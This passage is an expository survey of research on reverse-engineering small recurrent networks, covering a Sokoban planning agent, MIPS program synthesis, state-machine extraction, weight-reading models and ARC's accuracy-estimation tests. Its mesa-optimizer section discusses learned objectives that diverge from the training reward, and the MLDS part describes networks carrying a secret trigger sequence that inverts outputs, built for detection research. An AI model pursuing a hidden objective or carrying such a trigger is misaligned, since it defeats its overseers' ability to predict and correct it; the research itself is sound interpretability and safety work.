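The decoded plans seemed to grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the network whose weights they later analyzed. They found that the plan became longer and more accurate during thinking steps. The agent also often walked in circles early in a level. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles, so it probably circled mainly to gain time for planning.

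A probe combines many channels, so it does not reveal which weights build the plan. For the weight analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) and labelled them by what they appeared to represent:

| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
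| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, marked at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, marked across the whole board |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. If a box-right channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. A chain of active squares forms a route. Some channels mark planned moves with negative numbers instead of positive ones.

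Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels by trying to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the actual values, compared with 21% using the objects alone. Adding future moves also raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels, from 16% to 40%, so those channels may hold part of the plan too.

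### How the kernels build and correct a route

The combined encoder kernels start the plan. They activate squares near a box in the direction of a possible push, and squares near a target from which a push would lead towards the target. The plan therefore begins as separate pieces at the boxes and the targets.

Plan extension kernels in the recurrent layers lengthen these pieces. For a box-right channel, one kernel copies activity to the next square on the right, because a box pushed right arrives there. Another copies activity to the left, to find squares from which a box could enter the route. Turn kernels, which pass activity between channels for different directions, have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so plans tend to continue straight and turn mainly when the way is blocked.

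Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model because they contain the rule that a push moves a box one square. Each convolution extends a route by one square, so the three layers and three ticks allow several extensions per move. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. The best recurrent Sokoban agent had four layers, while the best non-recurrent agent had eight. A recurrent network can continue extending its plan on the next move instead of starting again, as a non-recurrent network must.

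The encoder and the object channels stop the extension by adding negative values at targets, at obstacles and next to boxes, which cancel the activity that would otherwise spread further. If a route runs into a wall, the output gate there is strongly negative. Multiplying it by the positive activity arriving through i gives a negative hidden state, which a standard output gate between 0 and 1 could not produce. The extension kernels then spread the negative value back along the route, which weakens the route.

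Finally, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, and the sigmoid in the input gate amplifies a small advantage for one direction into a large one.

### A small example by hand

In this map, B is the box, T is the target, # is a wall and a dot is open floor. Open floor also lies above the top row and to the left of the map, so the agent can get behind the box.

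```
      1  2  3  4
a     B  .  .  #
b     .  #  #  #
c     .  .  T  #
```

The box can go right along row a, which is a dead end, or down to c1 and then right to the target. The weights below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the example covers only the moves on these two routes.

The box adds 1 to "right" and "down" at a1. The target adds 1 to "right" at c2, because a push from there reaches it. At every update, a move's value becomes its starting contribution, plus half the value of each neighboring move in a straight line, plus a quarter of the value of a neighboring move around a corner. After one update, the part of the route that starts at the box has reached b1, and the part that starts at the target has reached c1. The moves at b1 and c1 are neighbors, so the correct route is complete.

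Further updates bring the values to the levels in the middle column. Once the route along row a reaches the wall, a4 takes the value −2, and the values settle again:

| Planned move | Before the wall responds | After the wall responds |
|---|---|---|
| Right from a1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right from a2 | 1 | 0 |
| Right from a3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Down from a1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Down from b1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right from c1 | 1 | 1 |
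| Right from c2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Right and down have equal values at the box's square until the wall takes effect, after which down's value is 0.5 higher. Suppose the competition multiplies each value by σ(10 · lead), where lead is that value minus the other. Down then keeps 99.3% of its value and right keeps 0.7%, so only one plan remains for the box. In the real network, some directions reinforce themselves more strongly than others, which breaks exact ties.

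To push the box down, the agent must stand above it. A kernel therefore copies activity from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel, one square higher. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path for the agent to that square. The grid next-action channels pick out the move planned at the agent's current square. Pooling then spreads this signal across the board, and the final layers read it. After the push, the encoder detects the box and the agent in their new positions and erases the completed move from the plan.

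### How the gates hold a later plan back

Two boxes may have to pass through the same square in different directions. If both moves were stored in the short-term channels, the competition would erase one of them, so the network keeps the later move in a long-term channel, which does not take part in the competition. Short-term channels mostly cover the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves roughly ten to fifty steps ahead.

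Taufeeque and colleagues traced a case where the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. A long-term "down" channel constantly sends its signal to the output gate of a short-term "down" channel, while a large negative signal from the short-term "right" channel keeps that channel's input gate, j, closed. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the negative signal disappears, j opens, and the plan to push down enters the short-term "down" channel.

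The simplified cell equation shows the effect of the gate. Suppose i and o are both 0.8 and μ is 0. If the sum inside j is −4, then j is 0.018 and the hidden state is only 0.01. If the sum rises to 2, j is 0.88 and the hidden state is 0.49. The long-term signal is the same in both cases, but the gate determines when it affects the hidden state.

### Tests of the account

If the path channels hold the plan, removing their memory should damage play much more than removing the memory of other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous position from a blank state, then replaced the values in one group of channels with the values from that run. Those channels could still respond to the board but lost anything they had built up over earlier moves.

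| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row matters most because it compares groups of the same size. The 10.5% drop also shows that the other channels hold some useful memory.

Next, they edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it would have chosen, and measured how often this worked across 10,000 moves:

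| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The nearly perfect scores at the top are weak evidence about planning, since these channels only pass on a decision. The improvement over the box probe is also small, from 82.5% to 86.3%, and each figure has a margin of error of more than two points. The probe's score is a best case, in which an edit counts as a success if it can produce any of the three alternative directions. Its average over individual directions was 49.3%. The movement channels' scores also count any alternative move as a success.

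Tests of single mechanisms link the weights to the algorithm more directly. On a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes stayed active, as the account of competition predicts. On another level, they forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They then repeated this change on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

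The account also suggested a repair. On large boards, activity fades as a route gets longer. If each extension kept 90% of the activity, 35% would remain after 10 squares but only 1.5% after 40. Just as a retention factor below 1 limits how long a neuron remembers, this loss limits how far the network can plan. The network solved a winding test level on a 20 by 20 board but failed on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions. (For these boards, a small readout replaced the final layers, which accept only 10 by 10 boards.)

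Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 made the routes extend further, and the network then solved the 40 by 40 level without retraining. On much larger levels, the activity still faded. A larger factor can help but can also make the network brittle. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while the activity on other squares became chaotic.

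Four more networks, trained from random starting weights, developed similar structures. An automatic method found 28 to 36 movement and next-action channels in each, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had extension kernels, and in most of them the directions clearly inhibited one another. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one training run, although the comparison covered only channel labels and weight patterns, not the effects of changing them.

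### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues call their reverse-engineering partial, both in 2025 and in the conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026). Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, they could not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly moving an obstacle or the agent can change the chosen plan. Routes also tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of in every direction, and the researchers did not find out how the network does this.

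The clean pattern of the extension kernels is an average over many channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the box-down kernels individually, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The average shows the overall direction in which activity spreads, but the deviations from it may also have a function, and perhaps account for some of the unexplained choices.

The Sokoban paper does not turn its account into a reference construction, as Zucchet and colleagues did for linear attention. A program that used only the described rules could play the same levels, and its solve rate would show how much of the network's skill those rules explain. The existing tests show that the mechanisms matter, but not that they are enough to produce that skill.

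### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The safety concern is that its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded, and that the difference may appear only in new situations. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Since the definition depends on internal structure rather than results alone, analyzing a network's weights is an appropriate way to test whether the network meets it.

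Taufeeque and colleagues say that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, as an earlier post about the same network, *Pacing Outside the Box*, had already said based on its behavior. A reader objected that the definition requires internal search, and asked whether the network might just use its extra time to compute more complex features of the current position. The 2024 probe study supported this doubt. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. A probe for the value of a plan had failed, and the benefit of thinking time was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

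The weight analysis answers much of this objection, because it shows that the network does a form of search, at least for one box at a time. The network can keep several routes for a box active at once. Each route gets stronger or weaker depending on what it runs into, and the strongest suppresses the others.

The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity along a route to a value function, which estimates how good an option is. But that activity is also the plan itself, and no separate part of the network scores complete plans. In the talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the activity "sort of a value function" and define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer.

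Taufeeque and colleagues tested what these values measure by starting the network with two partly planned routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left to plan and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one. They conclude that the network prefers whichever route connects first, although training penalized every step. Normally this makes little difference, since shorter routes usually connect sooner.

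They present this as a harmless case of a learned objective that differs from the training reward, but it could equally be a side effect of how activity spreads locally. In that case, the network would not represent an objective or compare the lengths of possible routes.

The main difficulty in Sokoban is coordinating the boxes, and the analysis does not explain how the network does this. A good route for one box can block another, so a full search would have to compare arrangements of all four, but the recovered algorithm handles each box separately. The case that the network is a mesa-optimizer is therefore good under the looser definition but incomplete under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

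Even if the network qualifies, its objective may be too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a report on the maze-solving network that led to the Sokoban research, calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. But the report considers the network's range of goals too limited for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

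## Automatic extraction of programs and state machines

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that trains a recurrent network on a task and turns it into Python code without human help. MIPS needs neither the hand labelling that researchers used on 96 channels to explain the Sokoban network, nor an initial guess at the algorithm, which Zucchet and colleagues needed before they could look for linear attention.

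The network has no gates. Its update is h′ = f(h, x) and its output is y = g(h′), where f and g are feed-forward networks with a linear last layer and ReLUs in any earlier layers.

### How MIPS turns a network into code

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that solves the task. It ranks about 75 million combinations of depth, width and hidden-state size, and trains five networks for each combination it tries. It moves up the ranking until one network gets every test example right, then searches back down for a smaller one that also does. MIPS therefore recovers the algorithm learned by a small network it trained itself, rather than by an existing network.

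The weights of this network usually look random, because training can mix the hidden neurons in any invertible way. MIPS looks for a mixture that makes the weights simple. Suppose a network has to output the sum of the last two numbers. It could store them as a and b, or it could store their sum p and their difference q:

```
as trained     p′ = x + (p + q)/2     q′ = x − (p + q)/2     y = p′
simplified     a′ = x                 b′ = a                 y = a′ + b′
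```

To find a readable version of the network that gives the same output on every input, MIPS evens out the spread of the recorded hidden states, then chooses coordinates in which the hidden dimensions affect one another as little as possible. It also simplifies the input weights, removes unnecessary constants, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this cleanup, the code for a network that added up the last five numbers contained constants such as 190 and 480. With it, the code passed each number along a row of five variables and added up the variables.

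Next, MIPS turns the hidden states into integers or bits. With a single hidden neuron, integers appear as values from an evenly spaced series. Michaud and colleagues give the example of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, whose gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. With more neurons, the points form a slanted grid, and a similar calculation finds its axes. Bits appear as 2, 4, 8 or more tight clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four.

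The network is now a lookup table that gives the next integers or bits for each combination of current values and input. MIPS fits a formula to each column. For bits, it compares a few standard ways of writing the function. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then searches all expressions of up to six symbols.

Binary addition shows the result. The network reads two binary numbers together, one digit from each per step, starting with the units. Its hidden states formed four clusters, so it stores two bits, and MIPS produced these update rules:

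```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here c and d are the new digits, a is the output digit, b is the carry, and ^ returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Adding 3 and 1 takes three steps:

| Step | Digits read | Old carry | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, starting from the units digit, is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. This is the addition method children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program. The network's hidden states could still drift out of their clusters on inputs longer than those in the data.

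### The score on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024. They counted a task as solved if the method's program was right on every test example.

| Solved by | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 19 | Running sum, number five steps back |
| MIPS only | 13 | Binary addition, parity of all bits so far, motion of a weight on a spring |
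| GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 | Largest number so far, more frequent of two digits |
| Neither | 19 | Balanced parentheses, running sum modulo 5 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, but we can't tell from these totals which method is better because the two had very different information. GPT-4 Turbo saw one input list of ten numbers with its output list, and had three attempts. Each MIPS network trained on at least 40 million examples. The benchmark also left out tasks that the recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so in all 30 of its failures, MIPS failed to extract a program from a network that worked.

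Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for these failures. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorted the grid of hidden states. A few wrong entries in the lookup table are then enough to prevent MIPS from finding an exact formula, although a person might still recognize the rule. This happened on the task of subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. Other networks, trained to find the most frequent digit, stored continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, and MIPS cannot represent these. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), presents MIPS as a proof of concept and reports that varying the threshold for accepting a grid between 0.01 and 0.1 does not change the results.

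### What gates would change

Gates would first interfere with the cleanup, in which MIPS mixes the hidden neurons to simplify the weights. MIPS can mix them freely because its network has a linear layer on either side of the hidden state, and these layers can undo the mixing. An LSTM or a GRU multiplies its state element by element, so in general only reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs leave the network's function unchanged. Training can therefore scramble the weights in fewer ways, but MIPS also has fewer ways to simplify them if the network spreads one quantity over several units.

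Whether MIPS could find integers in a gated network would depend on the network's design. An LSTM that counts in equal steps has evenly spaced cell states, but the tanh squeezes its hidden states together, so MIPS would have to examine the cell states. If a GRU's steps shrink as it counts, its states are not evenly spaced, and MIPS would have no integer grid to find.

A more basic problem is that the gated linear networks in the imitation and regression experiments have no finite list of states, because their inputs are real numbers and their memory neurons sum products of those inputs. These networks can be described by comparing polynomial coefficients, but not by a lookup table.

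### Clustering the states of gated networks

An older method describes a network as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for the next state given the current state and input symbol. Hou and Zhou (2018) applied this method directly to gated networks in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*. They compared networks with no gates, one gate (the minimal gated unit, or MGU), two gates (the GRU) and three gates (the LSTM). The MGU is a GRU that uses a single gate as both the update gate and the reset gate.

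One extraction method runs each trained network on a set of sequences, records its hidden state after every symbol, and groups similar hidden states into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the machine. For each cluster and symbol, the method counts which clusters come next and keeps only the most frequent one as the transition. A machine state is accepting if the network's classifier gives a positive answer at the cluster's center.

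One task was to recognize the string 0110 among all strings of four digits, and another was to detect three zeros in a row in strings of 5 to 20 digits. The first two columns of results give the average number of clusters the machines needed to reach 100% accuracy on the first task and 70% on the second. The other columns are for film reviews, for which the machines had only two clusters.

| Design | Gates | Clusters, 0110 | Clusters, 000 | Network's accuracy on reviews | Machine's accuracy on reviews | Agreement with network |
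|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 11 | 72 | 64.7% | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| MGU | 1 | 6 | 14 | 81.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| GRU | 2 | 11 | at least 159 | 81.1% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| LSTM | 3 | 15 | 32 | 72.0% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

Hou and Zhou conclude that a network needs gates but fewer are better, because the MGU gave the smallest machines. The MGU's machines for 0110 were close to what a person would write. Two of the five had five clusters, enough to represent the prefixes 0, 01, 011 and 0110 and strings that have already failed.

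The results on the second task are much less convincing. Detecting three zeros takes only four states: no trailing zeros, one, two, and already found. The MGU's machines needed 14 states on average to reach 70% accuracy. Always answering "found" would score about 57% on random strings of these lengths. Three of the five GRUs did not reach 70% even with 200 clusters. The number of clusters also does not rise steadily with the number of gates, and it depends on how the clustering method divides the states as well as on the network's algorithm.

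On the reviews, a two-state machine cannot keep the running total that other researchers found in LSTMs and GRUs. In the MGU's machines, mostly positive words such as "wonderful" led to the accepting state and mostly negative ones such as "dullest" to the rejecting state. After three positive words and one negative word, the total is still positive, but a two-state machine may already have switched to the rejecting state. Hou and Zhou suggest that the machines could replace the networks where people need to trust the decision. However, the machines agreed with the networks on 72–75% of reviews, so someone relying on a machine would mispredict the network on about one review in four.

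### What clustering loses by reading activity

Clustering recorded states shows which transitions happened on the chosen sequences, but not which ones the weights allow. Keeping only the most frequent transition also discards some that did happen. In one LSTM's state machine for 0110, this cut off four of the 13 states from the rest. Hou and Zhou attribute the machines' lower accuracy to the discarded transitions.

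Another loss may come from recording only part of each network's state. The networks had three layers of ten units, but each recorded point had only ten numbers. A three-layer GRU of this size carries 30 numbers to the next step, and a three-layer LSTM carries 60, counting its cell states. Two states can match in the ten recorded numbers and still lead to different later outputs.

An extracted state machine also doesn't show how the network makes its transitions, or whether they would stay reliable on longer inputs. We can answer such questions from the weights. For the single unit h′ = tanh(2h) discussed earlier, clustering would find two groups of states. We can prove from the weight of 2 that every state except 0 moves towards one of these groups, including states that no test sequence produced.

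### Training networks to read weights

Other networks might learn to read weights that people find hard to read. Herrmann and colleagues trained two collections of 1,000 two-layer LSTMs and saved each network's weights at nine points in training. The first collection generated strings, such as abbddd, from 216 languages, each of which fixes the differences between the numbers of a's, b's, c's and d's. The second recognized handwritten digits, and each network was given digits rotated by a different angle.

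An encoder had to summarize each LSTM in 16 numbers, from which another network tried to imitate it. Four encoders read the weights. Two never saw the weights but ran the LSTM on test sequences and read its outputs. These are the imitation errors, where lower is better:

| Encoder | Strings | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and spread of each layer's weights | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| All weights in one list | 0.045 | 0.024 |
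| Transformer reading weights neuron by neuron | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| Network that ignores the order of the units | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed test sequences | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Test sequences that adapt to earlier outputs | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On both collections, running the network worked better than reading its weights. Building the reordering symmetry into the encoder barely helped, so this symmetry was not the main obstacle. But the encoder with the symmetry built in was the most consistent at predicting simpler properties, such as an LSTM's accuracy or how long it had trained.

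The two better encoders are seriously limited for recovering algorithms because they use only a network's outputs. Herrmann and colleagues point out that such encoders cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways, as the counting networks A and C do.

*MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) presents a larger collection of networks for this kind of research, trained on the home computers of more than 2,200 volunteers. It contains 41,000 small GRU networks with 4,364 parameters each, which imitate five simple machines. Another 41,000 imitate altered versions of these machines, in which a secret sequence of three commands inverts the next three outputs. A third set contains 100,000 LSTMs with 136,846 parameters each, which imitate 100 random machines with 16 states.

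Clemens gave standard classifiers the raw weights as a list. The classifiers identified the right machine out of five for 87–100% of the ordinary GRUs. For the 100 LSTM machines, the best classifier was right 46% of the time and the others 3–23%, compared with 1% for guessing. On telling altered GRUs from ordinary ones, where guessing gives 50%, the best scores were 99–100% for three of the machines, 71% for the parity machine and 55% for another.

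These scores show that weights contain information about the training task, but not that the classifiers found an algorithm. One of the most accurate classifiers, naive Bayes, treats each weight as separate evidence and ignores how weights work together. It identified altered networks for three machines with at least 99% accuracy. It could do that using only a difference in the typical size of some weights, which could arise because one task takes longer to learn.

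### Language models given the weights as text

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could read a small network's raw weights and name the game it played. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) notes that critics questioned whether the wider results counted as reading weights directly, because the experiments on larger language models used code and repeated tests.

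*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested what a language model can do with a network's weights just by reading them. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, received every weight of an image classifier as text, rounded to three decimals. It had no tools and could not run the network. The classifiers were convolutional, not recurrent, and had about 125,000 parameters.

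When asked which dataset a network was trained on, the model answered correctly for three of nine unaltered networks. It identified both networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous set of photos of animals and vehicles, and one of two trained on cats and dogs. It mistook Japanese characters for the better-known MNIST digits, and answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photos of fast food. When asked to describe the images that a satellite-photo classifier with 99.57% accuracy was trained on, it described animals.

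Ahmed then changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, which doesn't affect what the network computes. The model correctly found which outputs now belonged together, but all nine pairs of class names it gave were wrong because it assumed the standard order. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each layer's arrays, the model still guessed CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

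The model did learn some things from the numbers, including that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. But it reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle. Most conditions had a single run, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader, so the test shows a limit of reading without tools rather than a general limit of the model.

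Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict the outputs of Transformers with about 2,000 parameters from their weights. The model learned to multiply a weight matrix by a vector with about 92% accuracy. When it had to compute a whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, the score of a method that ignores the block's weights. When ordinary code linked the steps and the model did only the multiplications, accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. A recurrent network's outputs would be harder to predict, because the network repeats its whole update for every element of the sequence.

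*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MIT experiments. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts on four networks, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. On three new games, Astra recovered where objects were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action did. Much of what it found was visible in a simple heatmap of the input weights.

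Their most successful recovery was of a network that Astra had written itself. It plays the game Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Both models could analyze the weights with code but could not run the network. Each translated it into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The programs showed that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

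This is close to full recovery of an algorithm from weights, but the network was unusually easy to interpret. Astra designed a strategy and encoded it in units that switch fully on or off, whereas a network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights. The gated linear network from the imitation experiment would be a good next test because it learned its weights through training, but few of them remain after the cleanup and its algorithm is already known.

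## Testing whether a recovered algorithm is complete and unique

The programs for the Breakout network matched it on every input tested. A program that does this may still describe only part of what the network does, and a different program may fit just as well. Researchers have separate tests for these two problems.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that wants to predict rare failures of AI systems, proposed a strict test of completeness in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, for other researchers to explain fully. ARC accepts an explanation only if the analyst can use it to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights. Running the network on sample inputs and counting the right answers doesn't qualify, because it assumes that the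 network treats all other inputs the same way. One ARC researcher applies this rule to every part of a network. If two neurons were correlated on 100 inputs, the analyst may not assume that they are correlated in general.

An estimate can follow this rule and still be poor. For example, if a network chooses among ten answers, an analyst could estimate its accuracy at 10% without examining anything. ARC therefore measures the quality of an estimate in two ways.

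One test compares an estimate made from the network's weights with one made by random sampling using the same compute. The estimate from the weights passes if its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling. For example, if a network's accuracy is 95.3%, running it on 1,000 random inputs gives an estimate that is typically off by √(0.953 · 0.047/1000), or 0.67 percentage points. Sampling is hard to beat for estimating ordinary accuracy but nearly useless for rare events. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million samples, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives this as the reason to look for a better method.

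The other measure is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024. It measures in bits how surprising a network's behavior is once someone has explained it:

```
total surprise  =  surprise of the explanation  +  surprise that remains
```

An explanation gains one bit of surprise each time it passes a check it had an even chance of failing. The remaining surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the behavior given the explanation.

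ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs:

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other half, and an OR joins them | 23 | 0 | 23 |

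The 23 bits consist of one for the OR, 15 for the positions of the NOT gates and seven for the pairs of AND and OR gates. ARC built the circuit by this rule, so no shorter explanation should exist.

ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that training did. Picking one of 2ⁿ equally likely settings takes n bits of selection. Both quantities involve judgment, because nobody measures the selection directly, and counting the OR as one bit of surprise assumes that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR.

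ARC asks for an estimate rather than a proof. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior, so its guarantees become very loose for large networks. When estimating, one may assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out.

### A network with ten weights

The *AlgZoo* networks that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and then name the position of the second-largest. Their update and readout are

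```
h′ = ReLU(W h + w x)          scores = R h
```

where x is the new number. The smallest has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to point to the smaller one. It has ten weights: two in w, four in W and four in R.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's value by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so ARC could set the two input weights to 1 and −1. From the signs of the weights and the sizes of the four weights in W, ARC then proved that the plane of possible inputs divides into six regions. In each region, the second score minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ positive.

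In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network can go wrong there only if the two inputs are almost equal.

The wrong answers occupy two thin wedges next to the line x₀ = x₁, each with an angle of about 1/4096 radians. Inputs from a normal distribution are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the predicted error rate is the wedges' share of the circle, (2/4096)/(2π), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Finding this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

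ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of a₀ and a₁ to one part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 |

The total is 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the amount of selection during training, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get so few answers wrong.

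The analysis also led to a network without errors. With every weight set to 1 or −1, the hidden state after both inputs is

```
h = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))
```

so exactly one neuron is positive, and it shows which number is larger.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible. A network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers applies a ReLU 160 times, and each ReLU may or may not set its value to zero, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a 32-weight network that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that the estimate amounts to full understanding.

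### A network with 432 weights

ARC has not managed to explain the next network it studied closely, which has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The weights of five neurons, after rescaling, are close to a simple pattern:

```
N₂′ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄)
N₄′ = ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄)
N₆′ = ReLU(N₂ − x)
N₇′ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x)
N₁′ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ − x)
```

Running these rules by hand on the numbers 3, 5, 1 and 2 shows what the neurons hold:

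| Neuron | After 3 | After 5 | After 1 | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₂ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| N₄ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| N₆ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| N₇ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| N₁ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

N₂ holds the largest number up to the previous step, and N₄ holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, which goes 3, 5, 5, 5. N₇ holds the running maximum minus the newest number. N₆ and N₁ each hold the same difference, but with one earlier number left out of the maximum. At the last step, N₁ leaves out the 5, so it holds 3 − 2 = 1. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest.

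ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima with 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't contain this reference construction unchanged. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. The other 11 neurons have many connections of similar strength, and small deviations from the simple pattern matter more as the neurons get more complex. The explanation therefore doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

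ARC's open challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so an estimate that matches 1,000 samples can use about three million. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies.

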